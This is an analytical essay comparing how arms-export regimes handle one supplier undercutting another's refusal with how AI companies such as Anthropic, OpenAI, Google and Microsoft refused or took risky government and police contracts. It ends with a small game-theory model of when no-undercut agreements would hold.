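# Preventing competitors from undercutting an AI company's refusal of a risky contract

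## What undercutting is and what arms exporters agreed to do about it

In arms export control, undercutting means supplying a customer, at any price, with what another supplier has refused them because of the risk. Governments that license arms exports have worked on the problem for decades, and companies that sell AI models now face a version of it.

Suppose an interior ministry wants a language model that will read citizens' private messages and rank the senders for arrest. The AI company it approaches forbids this in its usage policy. A term in a policy or contract that forbids customers certain uses of an AI model is a use restriction. The ministry asks the company to waive the restriction, but the company turns the contract down because it thinks the danger to the people on the list is too great. Three weeks later, a rival whose model is about as good signs at the same price, and the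 ministry gets its ranking. The first company's refusal has made nobody on the list safer, and the company has lost the money and any influence over how the ministry runs the system.

The story doesn't explain why the rival undercut the company. The rival may have known about the refusal and wanted the revenue, it may have weighed the same risk and honestly judged it smaller, or it may not have known that anyone had refused. Suppliers can prevent the last case by telling one another what they have turned down, but that does much less to stop a rival that wants the revenue or disagrees about the risk.

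If the ministry had wanted armoured vehicles, the manufacturer could not have decided on the sale alone, because a state would have had to license the export. A state's refusal to license a specific export is called a denial. An AI company's refusal of a customer is not a denial in this sense.

### How a state refuses an arms sale

The exporter applies for a licence to the government of the country it exports from. The Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025), a manual for licensing officials, defines the licence as a "formal authorisation issued by the national licensing authority". The paperwork describes the goods, gives their quantity or value, and names the end user and the country of destination. The end user often has to promise to use the goods only for the declared purpose, which is roughly the closest the arms trade has to a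 use restriction. Officials check the goods against lists of controlled items. These lists cover weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civil products with a military use, such as an industrial chemical that is also an ingredient of a nerve agent. The officials ask diplomats and intelligence services about the buyer before they grant or refuse the licence.

A denial blocks one transaction. It does not embargo the buyer's country or bind manufacturers in other countries, whose governments may not know about the application. The buyer can therefore take the same order to another country. Some governments also deny exports informally, which leaves no record for other governments to check. GAO's *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, named Australia, France and Japan among the governments that discourage exporters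 from filing applications likely to fail.

### From COCOM to the Common Position

An export control regime is an informal group of supplier states that agree on lists of controlled goods and on guidelines for licensing their export. Today's regimes descend from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which was stricter than any of them. Western governments set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to an embargoed country had to ask the committee for an exception, and any other member could block the sale by objecting. Members who followed this procedure could hardly undercut one another, because an objection blocked the sale for all of them.

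COCOM lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. Its 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015).

By then three narrower regimes existed. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1975 seven governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to tighten the conditions of nuclear trade. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published guidelines in 1978 and then did very little until 1991. It revived partly because of the discovery that Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had pursued a secret weapons programme with dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover. In 1992 the members extended their controls to dual-use goods and adopted a rule against undercutting in the same package. The group now has 48 member governments,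 according to its own account of its history, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, circulated.

Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran led to the formation of the Australia Group in 1985, which covers chemical and biological items. It had 42 participating countries and the European Union in December 2024, according to BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau. The G7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrict trade in missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear weapons. The MTCR, which has 35 members, expanded its purpose in 1992 to include missiles and drones that could deliver chemical and biological weapons.

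The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996 and covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. Its 33 founders included Russia and several other countries that COCOM had been meant to keep from getting technology. Its *About Us* page now lists 42 states. Membership of the four export control regimes overlaps heavily, and in 2002 GAO found that 28 states belonged to all four.

European Union members adopted their own Code of Conduct on arms exports in 1998. *The European Union Code of Conduct on Arms Exports*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes it as a political agreement under which states share licensing information and "in certain cases consult in advance". In 2008 the Council, where the member governments sit, turned the code into binding rules, the Common Position, but neither the European Commission nor the EU's Court of Justice reviews how members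 apply them. The latest amendment is the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025), dated 14 April. WorldECR (2025), a trade journal, reported that the Council renewed its commitment to "cooperation and convergence" in preventing exports that meet the criteria for denial. On the same day, the Council endorsed a revised User's Guide, which keeps its section on denial notifications and consultations.

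### Four strengths of rule

Stripped of their vocabulary, these arrangements ask a supplier for one of four things, each more demanding than the one before.

1. Tell others what you refused. Each member sends the rest a denial notification, a message saying what it refused, to whom and why. In the example, the rival would know before signing that a competitor had seen a danger. It would owe nobody an answer.
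2. Tell them after you undercut. A member that supplies what another refused must report having done so. The ministry still gets its system, but the rival cannot take the contract quietly, and the company that refused learns what its refusal achieved.
3. Consult before you undercut. The member must ask the refuser for its reasons before it decides. This is the usual no-undercut rule. Afterwards the member may still go ahead.
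4. Get everyone's consent. A single objection stops the sale, as in COCOM.

Asking for consultation or a report makes sense only once somebody has decided that two deals are the same. The usual term is an "essentially identical transaction", meaning a later request so similar to a refused one that the rules against undercutting apply to it. Arrangements differ on how similar the two requests must be.

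Most of the arrangements still in being settled on consultation.

| Arrangement and goods | Members | Strength | Key words | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM, embargoed technology (1949–1994) | 17 | Everyone's consent | No founding treaty to quote | None |
| EU Common Position, military equipment | 27 | Consult before, then explain | "shall first consult" | Article 4 of the 2008 text |
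| Nuclear Suppliers Group, dual-use goods | 48 | Consult before | "without first consulting with the State that issued the notification" | IAEA |
| Australia Group, chemical and biological items | 42 and the EU | Consult before | "will only be granted after consultations with that participant" | Australia Group |
| MTCR, missile technology | 35 | Consult before | "to consult each other before considering exporting an item on the list" | MTCR |
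| Wassenaar, sensitive dual-use goods | 42 | Tell after | "will notify" others of "an approval of a licence" that another member denied | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| Wassenaar, other dual-use goods | 42 | Tell what you refused | "will notify all licences denied relevant to the purposes of the Arrangement" | Wassenaar Arrangement |

GAO made the same distinction in 2002, reporting that three regimes oblige members to consult before approving an export similar to one that another member denied, while Wassenaar members need only inform the others after approving one. Later texts also state the consultation rule, including the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) and the MTCR's public account of its policy. BIS's *Missile Technology FAQs* explain to American exporters that if the United States denies a licence, its partners in all three regimes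 have agreed to consult it before approving the same or similar items for the same end user.

According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own history, its members decided in 1992 that they should consult before approving a dual-use transfer that another member has denied. But its published dual-use guidelines, in the revision the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), call only for suppliers to exchange information and consult "as necessary and appropriate". The stronger commitment is presumably in procedures that the group does not publish. Judging the group by the guidelines alone would place it too low on the scale.

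Wassenaar is weaker than its single line in GAO's comparison suggests. Under the July 2014 version of its founding document, one member's denial does not oblige the others to refuse similar sales. A member that approves an essentially identical transaction within three years of the denial must tell the others within 60 days. That duty applies only to goods on two lists of sensitive items, and at the time of GAO's review, more than three quarters of Wassenaar's dual-use items were on neither list. For those items, members report denials in bulk twice a year. For finished weapons, the information procedures call for reports of deliveries but not of denials. If Germany refuses to license a tank sale, the Common Position obliges France to consult Germany before licensing the same sale. South Korea belongs to Wassenaar along with both countries, but Wassenaar's procedures do not oblige Germany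 even to tell South Korea about the refusal.

The stronger no-undercut rules, those of the Australia Group and the MTCR, apply only to denials of listed items. They do not cover denials under what officials call catch-all controls, which let a government block an unlisted item because it suspects the buyer's purpose. BIS says many countries take those denials into account anyway, but no member has promised to do so.

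Stricter rules against undercutting did not come with stricter checking. In 2002 the three regimes that required consultation collected no reports of approved licences, so it was hard to tell from their records whether one member had undercut another. Wassenaar did collect reports of approvals, but according to US officials it aggregated them so heavily that nobody could use them to spot an undercut.

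### Why governments kept the last word

Governments deliberately left COCOM's veto out of the regimes that came after it. The Australia Group leaves the decision on each transfer to "the sole and sovereign judgment of the Government", Wassenaar makes it the "sole responsibility" of the exporting state, and the MTCR "does not take export licensing decisions as a group". The Common Position also leaves the decision to each member state's national discretion, and the Council of the European Union tells licensing officials that member states are "fully entitled to apply their own interpretations" even of the criteria for judging an application.

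Part of the reason is legal. In the history that the IAEA circulated, the Nuclear Suppliers Group argues that every state has the right to decide on its exports in any field of commerce. It adds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty places the duty to control nuclear exports on "each State Party". On that reading, a government that let a committee decide would still be responsible for the result.

Governments also have commercial and defence interests in arms exports. In the preamble to the *EU Code of Conduct on Arms Exports*, the member states acknowledge their wish to keep a defence industry and recognise a right to transfer the means of self-defence. Because arms exporters compete with one another, a government with a veto over its neighbour's sales could use it to protect its own manufacturers and call the objection a matter of security. The neighbour would have no good way to prove otherwise.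 None of the texts gives this risk as a reason against a veto, but the negotiators were very likely aware of it. The nuclear suppliers came close to stating it in the cover letter to their 2019 guidelines, which mentions the need to separate non-proliferation assurances from "commercial competition".

The main reason is probably that the members no longer agreed on whom to refuse. COCOM could require unanimity because its members had a common adversary. None of the four regimes that GAO examined names target countries, and Wassenaar members repeatedly tried and failed to agree on countries of concern, or even regions of unrest. Russia and the United States were both members, so a veto over individual sales would have given each of them power over the other's arms trade, and it is hard to imagine either accepting that.

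The Europeans had far more in common, but they also agreed only to consult each other. The Independent reported in 1998 that a government could go ahead with a sale another had refused as long as it informed the refuser, and that even this duty applied only when the contract was identical. David Andrews, the Irish foreign minister, had wanted a total ban on arms sales to governments with an identifiable record of human rights abuses. Ireland considered blocking the European code but let it through because it thought a weak code was better than none. Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, insisted that the code "was not toothless".

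The regimes adopt and change their rules by consensus, so a member can block a reform even though it cannot block another member's sale. Experts whom GAO interviewed or read said that Russia impeded agreement on putting more information into denial notifications. States will sometimes give up their discretion when the prohibited item is narrow and they can define it in advance. The only export that the MTCR guidelines prohibit outright is production facilities for the largest class of missiles and drones, those able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members do not need to consult one another about such exports, because no member is supposed to license them.

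### The question for AI developers

In the arms trade, a government judges the risk and a manufacturer loses the sale, but an AI company does both. If it asks a rival why the rival refused a customer, two competitors are discussing whether one of them should do business with a third party. If they agree not to, competition law may treat the agreement as a group boycott. No state makes their arrangement official. The customer may be a government with power over all the sellers, and a capable seller that never joined can take the contract whatever the members decide. Of the four strengths of commitment, only requiring everyone's consent would reliably have stopped the rival in the example, but it also looks most like a boycott. The question is whether competitors can lawfully use any of the three weaker ones and still change what the second seller does.

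## What happened when AI companies refused a customer

The best-documented refusal by an AI company came in February 2026, when Anthropic would not give the US Defense Department unrestricted use of its Claude models. A rival signed a deal with the department within hours of the department's deadline.

The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025 with Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). The contracts covered prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which is based on documents the outlet sued the government to obtain. By early 2026 Claude was the only model on the military's classified networks, where it ran through Palantir, a data-analysis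 contractor. The other three models were used only on unclassified systems, and their makers had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for that work, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic held to two use restrictions, which its chief executive set out on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). One ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei wrote that the government can already buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He therefore wanted the restriction to apply even where the surveillance was legal.

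The other restriction banned fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. Amodei thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence but that current models were too unreliable to run them. Anthropic was willing to support automated missile defence and said every version of its proposed contract allowed it, according to Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Fortune (2026) reported that the company enforced its limits through both contract terms and safeguards in the model.

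The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause and the safeguards removed. Defense officials said they had no plans to conduct mass surveillance or quickly deploy autonomous weapons. They objected to a private company deciding how the government could use AI, and they worried that Anthropic might raise questions at a critical moment, which Anthropic said it would not do. They also thought it unworkable to argue individual uses with a supplier. Emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, came out in court that summer and show the two men disagreeing over the same point (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic*).

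On Tuesday 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm that Friday to accept. The department's last offer included some of Anthropic's own wording on surveillance and autonomy. Anthropic thought the department could still set those limits aside when it judged that necessary, a person familiar with the talks said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). On Thursday Amodei refused to let Anthropic take part in two uses, but in the same statement he promised that if the department dropped Anthropic, the company would help it move to another provider without disruption.

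### How quickly the replacements came

xAI had moved first. By 19 February it had told the Pentagon that it accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification, and four days later a defense official confirmed a signed agreement in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Anthropic's final refusal was still three days off, but its objection to those terms was already public. Nobody was sure that Grok could do Claude's work, and officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult.

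OpenAI was a more plausible substitute. On Thursday evening its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic and that he would see whether a classified deal could respect them. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) noted that the Pentagon would find it far harder to replace Claude if other leading firms took the same position. Late on Friday, hours after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Altman announced an agreement with the department.

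That speed is a little misleading, because the two sides had been negotiating for weeks. On 6 February, OpenAI and the government signed a document about an expanded version of their contract, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). But only days before the two sides reached a classified deal, one of Axios' sources had described them as "not close" to one. The dispute with Anthropic probably sped up a slow negotiation.

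Google followed in the last week of April. On 1 May the War Department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies would put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Within nine weeks of Anthropic's refusal, the department had gone from one supplier of frontier models for its classified networks to several, and Anthropic was not among them.

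Removing Claude from the military's systems took much longer than signing its replacements. Hegseth had allowed six months for the handover. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September, after that deadline had passed, Michael put the work at about 90% complete. In the meantime the military kept using Claude. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that its uses included identifying targets in Iran. Michael also told reporters that military users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok far faster. He had led the negotiations against Anthropic, so his review of the replacements should carry somewhat less weight.

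When the only installed supplier refused, the customer therefore faced more than half a year of migration, even though rivals were willing to step in. Rivals signed contracts that permit the disputed uses, but these announcements don't establish that any rival's model has been used for mass surveillance of Americans or has fired a weapon on its own. Officials denied wanting mass surveillance at all.

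### The terms Anthropic refused and the terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI published the main clauses of its contract on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added language on 2 March. The table compares them with Anthropic's stated position.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Everything except the two excluded uses | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety protocols |
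| Surveillance of Americans | Excluded, even where current law allows it | 28 February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No weapons that choose and engage targets without a human, for now | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
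| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate exclusion | None that require a human's approval under the same authorities |
| Intelligence agencies | Lawful foreign intelligence work allowed | Department agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |
| Technical control | Safeguards in the model, as well as contract terms | Cloud only, with safety systems that OpenAI runs and OpenAI staff with security clearances involved |

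The weapons clause depends on the department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves "appropriate" undefined. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* pointed out that the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A weapon could satisfy the directive and still be one Anthropic would have refused to supply. But the clause does turn the department's existing policy into a promise to a contractor, which gives OpenAI grounds to terminate the contract if the department breaks it.

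OpenAI relied more on architecture, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon has to run its model on board, while OpenAI's contract covers only models running in the cloud. The Decoder replied that a drone could fetch its targeting decisions from a server with no human involved. That objection seems right, but cloud deployment still has an advantage because the operator of a server can monitor what runs on it and cut it off.

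OpenAI also said the contract refers to surveillance and weapons law as it stands today, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for Directive 3000.09 in the sentence about testing but not in the one about human control, and no published clause rules out later changes taking effect. This matters because no law forbids the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026) observed in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*. The senator asked Hegseth whether he planned to modify the directive.

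The first version was weak on surveillance. It banned "unconstrained" monitoring of "private" information, but read consistently with existing authorities, that ban would not obviously have covered Amodei's example of records that the government buys legally. The 2 March language directly addresses that example by naming "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that Altman conceded the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording still covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. If analysts searched a bulk dataset for foreign agents and the model profiled thousands of Americans in the process, the department could argue that it had complied. Warren asked specifically whether the contracts permit this kind of incidental surveillance.

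OpenAI's stated terms excluded intelligence agencies, which Anthropic already supplied, so on this point they were narrower than Anthropic's. But OpenAI said only that the department had "affirmed" the exclusion. The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that without the full contract, nobody outside could tell whether the affirmation was binding. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, told one critic that she had no obligation to share contract language.

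The papers that The Intercept later obtained raise doubts about how much technical control OpenAI kept. One version of the contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI and the Pentagon both replied that this was a draft and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The amendment dated 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight" that might settle the question, but the government blacked it out entirely. OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be accurate, but OpenAI chose which clauses the public could read.

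### Whether OpenAI undercut Anthropic

OpenAI defended its deal by saying it had supplied something different from what Anthropic had turned down. It said its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's, because it kept full discretion over its safety systems and kept its own staff involved. It argued that other labs had reduced their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI had also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it opposed the supply-chain-risk label. Altman said he wanted to de-escalate. The Decoder reported that he also thought Anthropic should have signed if its final offer was the same as OpenAI's.

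The condition in that sentence matters, because Altman also said he did not know the details of Anthropic's offer. OpenAI, like the rest of the industry, already knew about the refusal, so publicity had served the purpose of a denial notification, and it didn't stop OpenAI from selling. But OpenAI did not have Anthropic's account of which words it could not accept and why. A consultation would have supplied that, although we can't know whether OpenAI would then have acted differently.

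Mulligan also argued that critics could not consistently distrust the government's reading of OpenAI's contract while trusting it to honour Anthropic's. Her argument has some merit, since any contract depends on the other party honouring it. But a flat exclusion leaves less to interpret than a clause that refers to existing law and policy, and a breach is easier to show.

The critics focus more on bargaining power than on wording. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would have had far less room to maneuver if the leading labs had all refused, and OpenAI weakened the whole industry's position by acting alone. Other reporting suggests that the Pentagon understood this too. One of those involved acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three. In May, according to a New York Times report that Warren quotes, officials hoped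 the new deals with Anthropic's rivals would "push Anthropic to drop its reservations".

It is unclear how long a joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have held, since xAI had already signed and the Pentagon was threatening to force Anthropic to comply. It would probably not have stopped the Pentagon for good, but it might have left xAI's Grok as the only available substitute for some months, when officials did not think Grok was good enough. That would have been a decent bargaining position, and OpenAI gave it up for terms it had to renegotiate within three days.

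Warren asked Hegseth whether the department had offered any company narrower language than it offered Anthropic. OpenAI fairly clearly undercut Anthropic on weapons. Its clause relies on existing policy, which is what Anthropic objected to, so it is hard to see Anthropic accepting it. OpenAI arguably undercut Anthropic on surveillance at first too, though its amended text comes much closer to terms Anthropic might accept. In late March, after the amendment was published, Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) still called it doubtful that OpenAI's exact language would satisfy Anthropic.

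Google's later deal seems to have conceded more than OpenAI's. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to a report in The Information relayed by Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), whereas OpenAI says it kept discretion over its own. The contract reportedly says that Google's AI should not be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but an anonymous source in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* said Google had no veto. *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, from The Next Web, cautioned that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" comes from a single anonymous source, although the department's announcement a few days later used very similar words. If the reports are right, the two largest companies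 to follow Anthropic accepted progressively looser terms while claiming the same red lines.

### The employees who asked their companies to hold the line

On 26 February, before OpenAI had signed its contract with the Pentagon, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. They wrote that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". Such fear helps the buyer, because a company that expects its competitor to take the contract sees little point in refusing it.

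The letter passed 450 signatures within about a day, almost 400 of them from Google employees, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. About half the signatories stayed anonymous. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, and they verified that everyone who signed currently worked at Google or OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. According to The Decoder, more than 100 of Google's AI employees had separately written to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits.

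Neither company did what the letter asked. OpenAI signed the next day and lost at least one senior employee over it, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work. Nearly 600 Google employees signed another letter when news of Google's deal leaked in April, but Google went ahead. In February, however, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. xAI had also entered the contest, and OpenAI was on another team in a limited role, translating voice commands. Google's withdrawal got much less attention than Anthropic's refusal.

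### Three earlier refusals

In 2018, Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. After thousands of employees protested and several resigned, Google decided not to renew the contract and was wary of any defence work for some years afterwards, according to Fortune (2026). The programme continued, and Business Insider reported in December 2019, about nine months after Google's contract was due to end, that Palantir had taken over the work. Nobody has published enough to tell whether Google's departure slowed Maven, or whether Palantir accepted any limit that Google had wanted.

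By 2026 the software that grew out of Maven was running on Claude, and it was among the first systems that the Pentagon moved to other models after Anthropic's refusal. Google, whose refusal in 2018 had been costly, dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025 and signed its classified deal in 2026.

AI companies came closest to a joint refusal in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress on 8 June that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition software, which it later extended indefinitely. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it. None of the three companies mentioned an agreement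 with the others in its announcement.

Police departments could still buy facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia, which were already in the market when the three companies announced their refusals. Clearview made clear that it intended to stay. But few departments may have needed a new supplier. Smith said Microsoft was not selling facial recognition to US police at the time. Amazon never disclosed how many police forces used Rekognition, so nobody can tell how many departments switched suppliers and how many stopped using facial recognition.

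In the third case, Microsoft withdrew services from an existing customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Smith told Microsoft's staff that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft kept its other business with the ministry.

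By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings. According to The Guardian, they left a Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment, and whether it received the data remains unconfirmed. In October The Guardian reported that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon barred both companies from suspending service, even if Israel broke their terms of use. If that is right, Israel had protected itself in advance against a refusal by either company.

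### What the cases can and cannot show

In each of these cases a capable supplier was available, and the customer either used it or reportedly planned to. These cases don't show that rivals always take the work, because journalists tend to cover a refusal when the customer is powerful and employees protest, or when a competitor steps in. They usually don't report it when a company quietly turns down a customer and nobody else takes the job.

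Amodei's February statement mentions one of these quieter refusals, in which Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He did not say who supplied those firms afterwards or how good the substitute was. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had failed to reach terms with any company besides Anthropic. An estimate of how often undercutting happens would have to include refusals like these, so the four described below can't provide one.

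| Case | Who supplied afterwards, and how fast | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon "any lawful use" (2026) | xAI days before the final refusal, OpenAI within hours of the deadline, Google two months later. Migration took over six months | A rival that knows of a refusal may still sign, and replacing an installed model is slow | Whether anyone carried out the refused uses, or whether a joint refusal would have held |
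| Google leaves Project Maven (2018) | Palantir, reported in December 2019 | A programme can outlive its supplier's refusal, and the refuser can change its mind | Whether Google's exit delayed the work or changed its limits |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limit facial recognition (2020) | Specialists that were already selling to police | Several large firms can refuse at once and leave capable sellers outside | How many police forces switched and how many stopped |
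| Microsoft disables services for an Israeli military unit (2025) | Reportedly a planned move to Amazon. The data left the Dutch data centre within days of the first report | A customer can start moving before the supplier acts | Whether Amazon took the data, and on what terms |

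## Working out whether a no-undercut rule would change what sellers do

Whether a joint refusal by the leading AI companies would have held in February 2026 depends on why each was willing to sell, and outsiders can only guess at that. A small model can at least show which motives would let a no-undercut rule change a company's decision. All its numbers are invented and can be read as millions of dollars.

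### One contract and three companies that could take it

A customer wants an AI model for a dangerous use, and three companies can supply it. The contract is worth 200, but the winner loses 80 through damage to its reputation and staff departures. If anyone supplies the model, every company suffers a harm h, including those that refused. This harm might be regulation that follows a scandal, or how much a company's leaders mind the result. If all three are willing, each wins with probability one third. If all three refuse, each gets 0.

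A company that supplies alone therefore gets 200 − 80 − h, or 120 − h. If all the companies are willing to sell, each can expect a third of 120, minus the full harm, or 40 − h. A company that refuses while another company sells gets −h, because it suffers the harm and earns nothing. So a company that is sure of being undercut does better by selling, however large h is.

| Harm h to each company | All refuse | One supplies alone | All are willing | What would keep them refusing |
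|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | −30 | −110 | Assurance that the others will refuse |
| 50 | 0 | 70 | −10 | A promise with a penalty for breaking it |
| 10 | 0 | 110 | 30 | Nothing in the sellers' own interest |

With h = 150, no company wants to be the one that supplies. Each refuses if it is sure the others will, and the only danger is that they all sell because they expect one another to. But a company doesn't need to be completely sure. Suppose it thinks that neither rival will sell with probability p, and that otherwise exactly one will. Being willing to sell leaves it 30 worse off if neither rival sells and 60 better off if one does, since it would win half the time. Refusing is better when 30p is more than 60(1 − p), so p has to be above two thirds.

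That gets harder with more sellers. If each rival is 90% likely to refuse, the chance that two rivals both refuse is 81%, but the chance that seven all refuse is only 48%. The War Department named eight suppliers for its classified networks in May 2026, although several of them mostly host other companies' models. A single company that doesn't mind the harm can also remove the others' reason to refuse. If one of the three has an h of 10, it will sell whatever the others do, and then the two that would each lose 150 might as well compete for the contract.

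With h = 50, all three companies would still rather refuse together than compete, but assurance backfires because the surer a company is that its rivals will refuse, the surer it is of earning 70 by selling alone. A company that received a denial notification could then use it as a sales lead. The companies need a promise to refuse and a penalty of more than 70 for breaking it. No separate fine is needed if a company has made the promise publicly and breaking it would raise its losses in reputation and staff from 80 to more than 150.

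With h = 10, the companies expect to make 30 each by competing, so they have no shared interest in refusing and no rule among them would help. The public may still have a very strong interest in the companies refusing, because h includes only harm that the companies suffer or care about. Protecting the public would then take a law, or something else that makes the companies bear more of the harm.

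When h is above 120, assurance is enough; between 40 and 120, a promise needs a penalty; and below 40, the sellers prefer to compete. Consultation can move a company into a higher range if the refuser's reasons persuade it that h is larger than it thought. This is the strongest argument for consultation, and it applies to a rival that honestly judged the risk to be small. But the refuser escapes the harm if its rival also refuses, so the rival has reason to discount what the refuser says unless the refuser can show evidence.

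We can't tell which case applies just from seeing a company sign a contract. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's red lines and then signed. A company with a very high h might do that if it thought xAI would supply the department anyway, but a company with a low h would have signed too.

### How patient the companies have to be

If the same companies face similar contracts repeatedly, the threat of going back to open competition can serve as the penalty. How well it works depends on how much the companies care about later rounds. The usual measure is a discount factor d, the value today of receiving 1 in the next round.

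Take h = 50, and suppose that a single breach ends cooperation for good. A company that keeps its promise gets 0 in every round. A company that breaks it gets 70 now and −10 in every round afterwards, and that stream of losses is worth 10d/(1 − d) today. Keeping the promise pays if

70 ≤ 10d/(1 − d), which gives d ≥ 70/80 = 0.875.

With one such contract a year, the agreement can hold only if the companies discount the future by at most about 14% a year. Plenty of firms are that patient about money, but d also has to allow for the chance that the agreement collapses for some other reason. If a company has a d of 0.97 for money alone and sees a 10% chance of such a collapse each year, its effective d is 0.97 × 0.9, or 0.873, which is slightly too low for the agreement to hold.

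Secrecy makes the requirement stricter. If the breach stays hidden for one further round, the company collects 70 twice before its rivals respond:

70 + 70d ≤ 10d²/(1 − d), which gives d² ≥ 0.875, so d must be at least about 0.935.

The highest tolerable discount rate drops by half, to about 7% a year. If the breach stays hidden for three further rounds, d has to be about 0.967. Slow reporting therefore weakens enforcement, and arms exporters often reported late. GAO found that about half of Wassenaar's members were late in reporting their denials, and a denial is much less embarrassing to report than an undercut.

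The result is even more sensitive to h. For any h between 40 and 120, the required discount factor d is (120 − h)/80, which is 0.25 at h = 100 and almost 0.94 at h = 45. It is so high at low h because open competition is a weak threat when each company loses only 5 or 10 a round by competing. Someone designing an agreement would probably gain more by increasing what a company loses from a breach than by looking for patient members.

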